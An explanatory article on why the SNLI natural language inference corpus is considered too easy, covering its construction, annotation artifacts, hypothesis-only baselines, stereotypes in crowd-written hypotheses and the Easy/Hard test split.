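# Why the SNLI benchmark is considered too easy to measure natural language inference

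## What is SNLI, and what are the complaints about it?

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, is a set of 570,152 pairs of English sentences. Each pair has a label that shows whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Samuel Bowman and three colleagues at Stanford University released the corpus in 2015. Researchers have used it to train language-processing systems and, more controversially, to measure how well those systems understand text.

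The task behind it is natural language inference (NLI), which older work calls recognising textual entailment. A system gets a premise, which it must take as given, and a hypothesis, which it must judge against the premise. It answers with one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is, and contradiction that it is definitely false. Neutral covers the cases in between, where the hypothesis might be true but the premise does not settle the matter. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give random examples from the corpus, among them these:

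| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | neutral |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | contradiction |

"Definitely" has its everyday meaning here. The males on the soccer field could all be boys, in which case no men are playing, yet all five people who judged that pair chose entailment. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues concede in *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, the slides for a talk on SNLI, that its entailments are not strict in a logician's sense and rely on common sense.

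### Why inference looked like a good test

Researchers care about sorting sentence pairs into three classes mainly because a system supposedly has to understand the sentences to do it. *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding* (Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues, 2003) argued for this link with two sentences about a suicide bombing in Najaf, one saying that the bombing killed no civilians and the other that two civilians died in it. A reader who misses the contradiction cannot have understood both sentences. The paper therefore calls the detection of entailment and contradiction a "minimal, necessary criterion" of language understanding. It does not consider the criterion sufficient, because a reader also relates a text to the world and knows how things would have to be for the text to be true.

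They also saw how such a test could go wrong. Clear skin, for example, is a consequence of curing measles, but it is a poor measure of a cure because one can bleach the spots or cover them with make-up. They argued that inference is more than a symptom, based partly on intuition and partly on formal logic, which links deriving one statement from another to the conditions under which each is true.

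A more practical attraction of the task is that it tests understanding separately from other skills. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) point out in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that a translation or dialogue system must also solve other hard problems, so its score is an unclear guide to how well it understands meaning. An NLI system only has to pick a label, but to pick correctly across the whole range of English it must handle quantifiers such as "most", tense, belief, and ambiguous words and sentences. In their slides, Bowman and colleagues make the strongest claim, that correctly predicting entailments requires "every aspect of semantics except grounding", where grounding is the connection between words and the things they stand for.

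All of this applies to the task in general, but not necessarily to a particular set of test pairs. The set may contain few quantifiers and few distinctions of tense, or it may let a system find the label some other way.

### The earlier sets

Before SNLI, the main source of annotated sets for the task was the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describe how annotators built the first set from ordinary uses of language technology, such as question answering. For example, an annotator might take the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a sentence in which Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visits Prague. The hypothesis would be that Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister. A second person judged each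 pair independently. The organisers discarded every pair on which the two disagreed, along with others that looked controversial, which removed about a third of the total.

That left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing. There were only two labels, True and False, so False covered both contradiction and neutral. True also required less certainty than SNLI's "definitely". In the standard wording, which NIST, the US standards institute, repeats in *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a person who reads the text would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The pairs were still hard. Entrants in 2005 scored between 50% and 60% accuracy, while always answering True would have scored 50%.

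This kind of careful work does not scale to large datasets. Bowman and colleagues say each RTE set has fewer than a thousand examples. That is true of each part of the 2005 set, but the full set has 1,367 pairs.

A larger dataset, SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), appeared in 2014. It has about 10,000 sentence pairs, 4,500 of them for training by Bowman and colleagues' count. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, simplified descriptions of photos and short videos, then rewrote each one using fixed rules. "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" became a sentence with a similar meaning (the turtle hunts for food), a denial (it is not hunting for fish) and a scramble (a fish hunts for a turtle). They then paired the resulting sentences and asked ten people to judge each pair.

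The recipe for a contradiction was often to add a "not", so one team in the 2014 competition reported that it could detect 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for negative words. Marelli and colleagues themselves objected that such tricks do not contribute to a true understanding of sentence meaning.

Size mattered because neural networks need a great many examples to learn from. Bowman and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence word by word, on SICK alone. It got every training pair right but only 71.3% of the test pairs, as one would expect of a system that had memorised its examples. The same design reached 80.8% when it was trained first on SNLI and then on SICK. Some existing sets were large enough, such as the Denotation Graph with 728,000 pairs, but software had assigned their labels, which were noisy. Bowman and colleagues also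 objected that the older sets left it unclear whether two sentences about, say, a sinking boat concern the same boat, which can affect the right label.

### How SNLI's pairs came about

To build a large dataset, Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, and had them write the hypotheses in their own words. Most of the premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of some 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photos. Other crowd workers had written those captions, so they describe the pictures fairly literally. The photographers might have written captions like "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", which is of little use as a premise. About 4,000 training pairs from a pilot study have premises from another collection, VisualGenome.

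Each worker saw a caption but not the photo. From the caption and general knowledge, the worker had to write three "alternate captions" for the unseen photo: one definitely true of it, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included a worked example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write:

- "There are animals outdoors", which is definitely true and gives an entailment pair;
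- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true and gives a neutral pair, since the caption mentions neither the dogs' age nor a stick;
- "The pets are sitting on a couch", which is definitely false and gives a contradiction pair, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

Workers did not see the photo because they might have used details missing from the caption, such as the dogs being brown, and nobody could then recover the right label from the text. The instructions still referred to a single photo, so both sentences described the same scene. This mostly resolved the question of whether two sentences about a sinking boat refer to the same event. Workers wrote one sentence per label for each caption, so the three labels appear in nearly equal numbers.

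Within these limits, workers could write what they liked. There was no minimum length, and they could write a phrase instead of a full sentence. Most hypotheses were short, averaging 8.3 words compared with 14.1 for premises. Bowman and colleagues wanted this freedom because they thought it led to richer examples than the string editing used for earlier datasets.

About 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI's 570,000 pairs, an average of some 230 each, and people who write that many to order tend to fall into habits. The researchers noticed some of this at the time. A few workers reused one sentence for many captions, and the project's FAQ warned against the practice. Slides by Bowman and colleagues record about ten updates to the FAQ "to discourage overly regular data".

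### Relabelling and scoring

To check the labels, the researchers had four more people label each of 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus. With the writer's intended label, this made five votes per pair. An early batch contained some random guessing, so the researchers deleted it and restricted the job to about 30 workers they trusted.

Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. The vote was unanimous on 58% of the pairs, but some gold labels had only three votes. For example, one premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and its hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. That pair got three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, so its gold label is neutral. In about 2% of cases, no label got three votes. Those pairs have a dash instead of a gold label,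 and Bowman and colleagues excluded them from training and scoring.

The corpus has a fixed split of 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development (tuning a system while building it) and 10,000 for the final test. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one part, so systems are tested on premises that were not in their training data. Every development and test pair went through the second round. By subtraction, only about 37,000 training pairs did, so more than nine in ten training labels come solely from the person who wrote the hypothesis.

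The score on SNLI is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the system's label matches the gold label. Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual one is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that ignores both sentences and always gives the most common label. Williams and colleagues report a baseline of 34.3% for SNLI's test set, slightly above the one third that perfectly balanced labels would give.

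Blind guessing scores higher on some test sets than on others, so a higher score can be a smaller gain over guessing. Bowman and colleagues ran an older entailment system on several sets, with contradiction and neutral merged into one label. Blind guessing then scored 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK. The system scored 75.0% on SNLI and 78.8% on SICK, so its gain over guessing was smaller on SICK even though its score was higher. On the normal three-label task, the best model in the 2015 paper reached 78.2%. The highest published result listed on the official web page, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, is 93.1%, from 2021.

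SNLI's best-known successor is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI), a set of 433,000 pairs that Williams and colleagues collected in nearly the same way. Its premises come from ten genres of written and spoken American English instead of photo captions. The genres include fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents.

### The complaints

By 2025 the complaints about SNLI were familiar. In *MorphNLI*, Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) present a system that turns the premise into the hypothesis by small edits and judges each edit separately. They tested it on MultiNLI and SICK, and explained in two sentences why they hadn't used SNLI. They wrote that some of SNLI's own creators had found that it "is not sufficiently demanding to serve as an effective benchmark". That quotation comes from the MultiNLI paper, and Bowman is the only person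 who worked on both corpora. Negru and colleagues added that SNLI leaves out temporal reasoning and the "compositionality of logic", and that its labels assume the same participants and concepts in both sentences.

For support, Negru and colleagues cite the MultiNLI paper by Williams and colleagues, and *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* by Jiang and de Marneffe (2022). These papers only partly support their complaints. Williams and colleagues list time, belief and modality (words like "should") as too rare in SNLI to affect scores, but they don't list logical composition. Jiang and de Marneffe describe SNLI as limited to visual scenes, but they treat the assumption of shared participants as part of the NLI task in general. Negru and colleagues also used about 10,000 SNLI pairs as source material for training their editing model.

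Critics make four complaints about SNLI. The first has perhaps done the most damage, though the two sentences in *MorphNLI* omit it. It concerns annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the workers' writing that give away the label, so that a system can often guess it from the hypothesis alone. The second is that some kinds of reasoning are missing. Four months after the release, Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, acknowledged that scene descriptions leave out tense, timelines, opinions and beliefs, and later critics added logical structure to the list. The third concerns the coreference assumption, the convention that the people, things and events in the two sentences are the same ones. This is natural for two captions of one photo but much less so for two sentences from anywhere else. The fourth is the lack of headroom, or room for improvement. By 2017 the best systems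 were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, too close for the test to separate one strong system from another.

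## How can the label be guessed without reading the premise?

A gold label describes how two sentences relate, so it should not be possible to guess it from one of them alone. For example, the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool", used by Tsuchiya (2018) in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives no reason to prefer one label over another. It follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool and contradicts a premise about two women swimming there. If the premise says only that two people are swimming there, the label is neutral.

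A hypothesis-only baseline tests whether labels across a whole corpus can be guessed without the premises. Researchers train a classifier on only the hypotheses and their labels, then score it on the test set's hypotheses. Of the 9,824 SNLI test pairs with a gold label, Tsuchiya counts 3,368 entailments, 3,237 contradictions and 3,219 neutral pairs. If the hypotheses held no clues to the labels, the classifier should score near the majority-class baseline of 34.3%, the accuracy of always guessing entailment.

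### What the test found

Three groups independently published the test in 2018, and all got roughly twice that score. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as a bag of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. Bowman, the first author of the SNLI paper, was a co-author.

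Tsuchiya used an even simpler method, a Naive Bayes classifier on single words. For each label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by the frequency of each of the sentence's words under that label, then picks the label with the highest product. It ignores word order. Its accuracy was 63.3% and fairly even across labels, with 68% of the entailments and 61% of both the neutral pairs and the contradictions identified correctly.

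Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reported the highest of the three scores, 69.0%, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They took InferSent, a neural network that was competitive on SNLI at the time, and removed the half that processes the premise. The modified network beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. On one of those six, it also beat the best published system, which had access to both sentences. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request.

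Tsuchiya also suspected the writing process, because the same classifier scored 56.7% on SICK, the same as always answering "neutral". SICK covers similar scenes, but its sentences came from rewriting rules. The comparison is weaker than it looks because SICK has about 120 times fewer training pairs, which gives a classifier much less chance to learn any clues. SICK also has shortcuts of its own, as the negation trick from the 2014 competition shows.

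In 2015, Bowman and colleagues tested a classifier that compared the two sentences by length and by how many words they shared, without knowing which words these were. It scored 50.4%, compared with the 67% that fastText scored from the hypothesis alone. On SNLI, the words of one sentence are therefore more useful for guessing the label than this kind of comparison between two. Bowman and colleagues' best classifier scored 78.2%, and its inputs included every word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis, which is practically everything that fastText had. They reported results for versions of it without some of the word features, but not for a version without the premise.

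A classifier that scores 67% without the premise could be finding the label from clues in only half the pairs, because guessing would get a third of the rest right. Half the pairs plus a third of the other half is about 67%. Real clues mostly make a label more likely instead of settling it, but "half" is still a better description than the "two thirds" that Gururangan and colleagues use for their result.

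General knowledge can also help a classifier beat the baseline, because some hypotheses are true or false whatever the premise says, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Poliak and colleagues found a dataset where much of the gain seemed to come from such knowledge. Their classifier had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. They consider this a different sort of bias, since knowing such facts is arguably part of understanding language. SNLI offers few opportunities for it, because general knowledge isn't enough to determine whether the man in a particular photo is asleep.

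### The clues, label by label

Gururangan and colleagues print three hypotheses that one caption received:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. But a reader can guess without seeing the caption that the labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order.

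Entailed hypotheses tend to be vague, because a less specific version of a true sentence is usually true as well. If a caption mentions a dog, a guitar or a beach, a worker can safely write that there is an animal, an instrument or something happening outdoors. Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and men and women with "person" or "human". The word "outdoors" suggests entailment partly because of the photos themselves. Bowman and colleagues note that most of the scenes are outdoors, so the word would often be true whatever the workers' habits.

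To write a neutral hypothesis, a worker has to add something that could well be true but that the caption doesn't settle. Workers can do this with an adjective, by calling the man tall or sad, or with a superlative, such as a "favorite" toy or the "first" race. They can also easily add a reason or purpose, because captions describe what people are doing and seldom why. The word "because" is therefore a sign of a neutral pair, as are phrases like "to help provide for her family".

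The obvious way to write a contradiction is to deny the caption with "no", "nobody", "never" or "nothing". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only in contradictions. The other way is to describe something incompatible with what is happening. Sleeping rules out almost any other activity, and Poliak and colleagues found that three of their top ten contradiction words referred to sleep. Being naked contradicts any description of clothes. "Cat" is also on the list, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

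Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted such words in about 134,000 SNLI training pairs. These are some of the more common ones, with the share of their occurrences that fall under the label:

| Label | Word | Occurrences | Share under this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | Humans | 128 | 95% |
| entailment | least | 78 | 92% |
| neutral | tall | 418 | 85% |
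| neutral | first | 298 | 87% |
| neutral | vacation | 141 | 94% |
| contradiction | sleeping | 1,747 | 84% |
| contradiction | Nobody | 592 | 93% |
| contradiction | couch | 477 | 81% |
| contradiction | cats | 199 | 89% |

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Neutral hypotheses often add details, which makes them longer. Their median length is 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and a similar share of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. They suspected that many workers had written entailments by deleting words from the caption. To check, they counted the hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise, and found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses fit this description, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier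 can't measure this overlap without the premise, but it can use the shorter length that results from deleting words.

### Measuring how much a word gives away

To find the clue words, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word}) \times p(\text{label})}$$

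The numerator is the share of all hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The denominator is the word's overall share multiplied by the label's overall share, which gives the share expected by chance. If the word and label are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Here is an example with invented counts. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 hypotheses for each of the three labels. Some word occurs in 100 of the contradictions (1%), 10 of the entailments and 10 of the neutral hypotheses (0.1% each). Then:

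- p(word, contradiction) is 100/30,000;
- p(word) is 120/30,000;
- p(contradiction) is 1/3.

The ratio is 2.5, and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is about 0.92. Of the 120 hypotheses with this word, 100 are contradictions, so a classifier that labels them all "contradiction" is right 83% of the time. The ratio is this 83% divided by the one third expected by chance, so it can't exceed 3 when there are three equally common labels.

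A word that occurs only once in the corpus reaches that maximum, so a plain PMI ranking would fill with rare words and typos. To avoid this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each raw count. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, then has a count of 101 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, and its ratio drops from 3 to about 1.01.

PMI has the opposite problem with very common words, because it rates them low if they lean only slightly towards one label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a proper test of language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label. In SNLI, each word should therefore occur under each label a third of the time. They measured departures from this with a standard statistic:

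$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \,/\, n}}$$

where p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label and n is the number of occurrences. Suppose a word has 40% of its occurrences under one label. If it occurs 100 times, z is 1.4, which could easily be luck. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is 14. Since they tested 28,000 words at once, they set a very strict threshold, which works out at about 5.

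Many words passed this test, including common ones that few people would think to ban from a test set. The two words most strongly associated with neutral were "for" and "to", which fits the annotators' habit of adding purposes. For entailment, "there" ranked first and "near" ranked fifth.

The words most strongly skewed toward one label are mostly uncommon. None of the five contradiction words that Gururangan and colleagues rank highest occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak list ten frequent giveaway words for each label, and these thirty words occur about 7,200 times in their 134,000 hypotheses, so they can affect little more than 5% of the pairs. When Proebsting and Poliak gave a Naive Bayes classifier only the ten most informative words, it barely beat the majority-class baseline. With the full vocabulary it reached 64%, and BERT, a much stronger language model,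 reached 72%. The score therefore comes from many different clues, most of them small, and removing the famous ones, like "nobody" and "sleeping", would leave most of the problem in place.

### Why the workers left clues

The simplest explanation is that the workers were saving time. They had to write three sentences for every caption, and the same tricks work for nearly all of them: deleting a few words for entailment, adding a reason for neutral, and saying that the person is asleep for contradiction. Poliak and colleagues point out that the instructions gave workers no guidance or incentive to write less obvious sentences. They also find the repetition unsurprising, because people in psychology studies often give the same answers as each other when they list the properties of everyday objects.

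The instructions may have made the problem worse. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the worked example about two dogs contains "animals" and "outdoors", drops the number of dogs, and uses a purpose clause ("to catch a stick") for the neutral sentence. They think this example likely primed the workers. Later word counts fit this idea. "Couch", from the example's false sentence, is a giveaway for contradiction, and "there", the strongest entailment word in the test by Gardner and colleagues, is the first word of the example's entailed sentence.

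This evidence is only circumstantial. "There are" is a natural way to begin a description, and a couch is an obvious place to put someone when contradicting a caption set outdoors. Better evidence for priming comes from other datasets. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering and none for NLI. On average, about 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed one dominant word pattern, and so did about 61% of what the workers then wrote. For two of the benchmarks, the dominant pattern was substantially rarer when workers wrote sentences without seeing examples in the instructions. SNLI's creators ran no such comparison, so it is unknown how much of its clue problem comes from the example about two dogs.

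Haste and priming may not fully explain why the labels are so easy to guess. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, with small changes to the output format, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models were under no time pressure, but the labels of their hypotheses were even easier to guess. BERT reached between 86% and 96% accuracy from the hypothesis alone. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by saying that people were "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set built from its hypotheses. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written SNLI sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

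The request itself may produce many of the clues. Anyone who can't see the photo will tend to generalise when asked for a caption that is "definitely true" of it, and to add details when asked for one that "might be true". But the language models had learned from human writing, possibly including SNLI, so their hypotheses aren't independent evidence for this. They didn't copy SNLI word for word, though, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same caption and label.

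Whatever the cause, collecting more sentences in the same way would not help. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simplified model that has two labels instead of three. A writer thinks of sentences in which some word is equally common under both labels. If the word turns up with the label that feels less natural, the writer throws the sentence away with probability r and thinks of another. Among the sentences that survive, the share with the favoured label is

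$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the writer has no such habit, r is 0 and the share is one half, as it should be. If the writer rejects half of the unnatural cases, the share is two thirds, and if the writer rejects all of them, it is 1. The share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so SNLI's main selling point, its size, only lets a classifier estimate the skew more precisely.

Deleting the guessable pairs wouldn't easily solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no". The word would then occur mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and would become a clue to those labels instead. They also stress that the clues don't make any individual label wrong. A system should know that "animal" follows from "dog", and the problem is only that "animal" appears much more often in entailments than elsewhere. They therefore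 suggest balancing the clues across the labels rather than removing them.

### Stereotypes

Workers describing a photo they can't see often fill the gaps with whatever seems typical, which can mean a stereotype when the photo shows people. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for these stereotypes a year before the hypothesis-only results. They also used PMI, but between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. When a premise mentioned women, the hypothesis was unusually likely to contain "gossip" or "husbands". For men, the words included "supervisors" and "contractors". Premises about Asian people were associated with hypotheses about food and eating.

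Some individual pairs are much cruder. One caption describes Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, and the worker's "might be true" sentence is that they are terrorists. Another describes an African American man looking at meat hanging outside a building, and the "definitely false" sentence is that he is in jail.

The gender stereotypes looked strongest in neutral hypotheses. Rudinger and colleagues suggest this is because the requirement that a sentence "might be true" constrains the writer least. In contradictions, they noticed that workers often just replaced a race or nationality given in the caption with a different one. Stereotypes about race, religion and age were less pronounced in the word statistics, but the researchers warn against concluding that they are rare. Gender is easy to see in a photo and comes up constantly in the captions, while many of the other groups appear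 too seldom for word counts to show much.

A model mostly needs the premise to use these associations, so they add little to a hypothesis-only score. They matter more for systems that learn from SNLI. A neutral label doesn't mean the sentence about terrorists is true. But as Rudinger and colleagues point out, a system might treat every neutral statement as equally likely to be true or false, and that would do the most harm to the groups people write such things about.

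## Do models that read both sentences still rely on these clues?

The hypothesis-only classifiers had to use clues because they were not given the premise. A normal NLI model gets both sentences and may or may not use the same clues. A successful hypothesis-only baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it" (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person with examples that make cheating possible. The person can only get the answers by cheating if the teacher hides half of each example, but may still learn to do the task properly when given the whole of each one.

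### The Easy and Hard pairs

In the paper that reported the 67% score, Gururangan and colleagues also tried to measure how much models rely on clues in the hypothesis. They split SNLI's test set into an Easy subset, containing the pairs their fastText classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard subset, containing the rest. The Stanford NLP Group now distributes the Hard subset on the corpus's official page. They then trained three strong models on the ordinary training set and scored them on each subset. The models were the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), which pairs up similar words in the two sentences and compares them, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), which does this after an LSTM has processed each sentence, and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

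| Model | Full test set | Easy | Hard | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 23.0 points |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 21.3 points |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 20.7 points |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models owe "the bulk of their success" to the Easy pairs. That is true, but it would be true of almost any model, because there are twice as many Easy pairs as Hard ones. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, count 3,261 Hard pairs among the 9,824 in the test set. That leaves 6,563 Easy pairs, or 66.8%, so a model's overall score is

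$$\text{Full} = 0.668 \times \text{Easy} + 0.332 \times \text{Hard}$$

For DIIN this gives 62.4 + 24.1 = 86.5, so 72% of its correct answers come from Easy pairs. A model that ignored the clues and was equally accurate on both subsets would still get 67% of its correct answers from Easy pairs. This five-point difference is only weak evidence that DIIN relies on the clues.

The gap in accuracy between the Easy and Hard pairs is better evidence that the models rely on these clues. If the subsets are otherwise alike, a model that ignores the clues should do about equally well on both. These models were wrong about four times as often on the Hard pairs. But they can't have relied on the clues alone. A model that copied fastText's answers would get every Hard pair wrong, and random guessing would get a third of them right. The three models got about 70% right, so they must have made considerable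 use of the premise.

The Hard pairs aren't free of clues, either. In many of them, a clue is present but suggests the wrong label, as when a hypothesis says that a man is sleeping and the premise agrees. Vu and colleagues trained their own hypothesis-only LSTM, which scored 68.5% on the full test set but only 25.6% on the Hard pairs, well below random guessing. A model that gives such clues even a little weight will do worse on Hard pairs than on pairs with no clues. The Hard score therefore probably underestimates what a model can do without clues, just as the Easy score overestimates it. When *HypoNLI* (2020) chose pairs differently, by patterns in the hypotheses, its Hard sets were more difficult for models than the original one.

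Much of the drop on Hard pairs comes from one label. Vu and colleagues give separate scores for BiMPM, another model that matches the two sentences word by word:

| Label | Full test set | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| contradiction | 86.3% | 77.6% |
| neutral | 82.8% | 59.4% |

A Hard neutral hypothesis is one that fastText did not label as neutral, perhaps because it has few extra words, no superlative and no "because". Without these signs, a model has to detect a small detail in the hypothesis that is missing from the premise. BiMPM often failed to do this, although it labelled about 94% of the Easy neutral pairs correctly.

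### Are the Hard pairs simply harder?

All of this assumes that the subsets differ only in their clues. The Hard pairs could also have more wrong labels or require harder reasoning, and then even a model that never uses the clues would score lower on them.

Vu and colleagues checked the labels of 527 random test pairs, 176 of them Hard, with at least two people judging each pair. For example, they rejected the entailment label on a pair whose premise describes a muzzled greyhound running around a track and whose hypothesis is that the dog is racing other dogs. They rejected 7% of entailment labels, 16% of contradiction labels and 2% of neutral labels in the whole sample, compared with 6%, 10% and 1% among the Hard pairs. The Hard sample is small, but it gives no evidence that wrong labels explain the gap.

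The Hard pairs also seem to require similar reasoning to the full sample, based on labels from the same annotators. In both groups, 32% of the hypotheses added a detail that the premise lacked. World knowledge mattered in 18% of the full sample and 19% of the Hard pairs. Generalisations, such as from "a group of people on the beach with cameras" to "people are on a beach", were slightly less common among the Hard pairs (26% compared with 31%). These categories are broad, though, and some added details can be much easier to miss than others.

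The remaining possibility is that people disagree more about the Hard pairs. Gururangan and colleagues report no human score for them, although every test pair has five votes, which would make the comparison easy. Pairs that researchers selected in other ways provide some indirect evidence. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used AFLite, an algorithm that removes the pairs a chosen model finds predictable. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators had agreed about the pairs that remained. The paper does not establish whether those pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

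*MERGE* (2025) found something similar among the pairs that every model it tested got wrong. There were only 30, from SNLI and two MultiNLI sets, and people had disagreed a lot about two thirds of them. In one, a man and a lady sign copies of books, and the hypothesis says that two people sign copies of "their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote. But the premise doesn't say that the book is their latest, or even that it is a novel.

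Both studies selected pairs that are difficult for models that read both sentences. The Hard subset instead contains pairs that are difficult for a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, and there is less reason to expect people to disagree about those. Some of the gap may still come from ambiguity, especially in the neutral pairs, where people must decide how much the hypothesis has to add before the pair counts as neutral.

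Another approach is to weaken the clues in the training data and keep the test pairs the same. If models do badly on Hard pairs because they have learned the clues, this should improve their scores. In 2022, *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* reported that a model trained on a debiased version of SNLI scored 2.48 points higher on the Hard subset than the same model trained on the original. The test pairs didn't change, so their difficulty can't explain the gain. But the gain is small compared with the gap, so either the debiasing left many clues in place or much of the gap has another cause.

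Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, kept the training pairs unchanged and added people's explanations of the labels. They trained BERT to give more weight to the words in those explanations. One explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the important words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims", and "swims" is only in the premise. The method raised BERT's score by 0.40 points on the full test set and 0.79 on the Hard subset. When they shuffled the weights so that these no longer matched the explanations, the Hard score fell below that of ordinary BERT. This suggests that BERT had been giving too little weight to the relevant words, although the effect is again small.

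Stronger models have reduced the gap without any special treatment. Stacey and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 89.8% on the full test set and 79.4% on the Hard pairs, averaged over 25 training runs. By the formula above, its Easy score must have been about 95%, which makes the gap about 16 points. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues trained 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. The best Hard score was 85.5%, 6.6 points below the same model's score on its ordinary test set. This again implies an Easy score of about 95%, so the gap was about 10 points, half of what it was in 2018.

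The improvement is smaller when measured by error rates. DIIN and BERT were both about four times as likely to be wrong on a Hard pair as on an Easy one, and for the best model in the 2023 study the ratio was still about three. Better models make fewer mistakes on both kinds of pair, but they are still wrong more often when the hypothesis alone suggests the wrong answer.

### Changing the premise

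Srikanth and Rudinger tested more directly whether models use the premise. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI's hypotheses alone and another on the full pairs. The hypothesis-only copy scored 70%, and the copy trained on full pairs scored 91%. The second copy was also usually more confident in the correct label, so the premise evidently made some difference.

Their main experiment used test pairs whose labels seemed easy to guess because either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled them correctly. The researchers rewrote each premise to make a different label correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one original premise, a little girl walks an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, the girl sits on an ox that is carrying her through the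 middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is now entailed.

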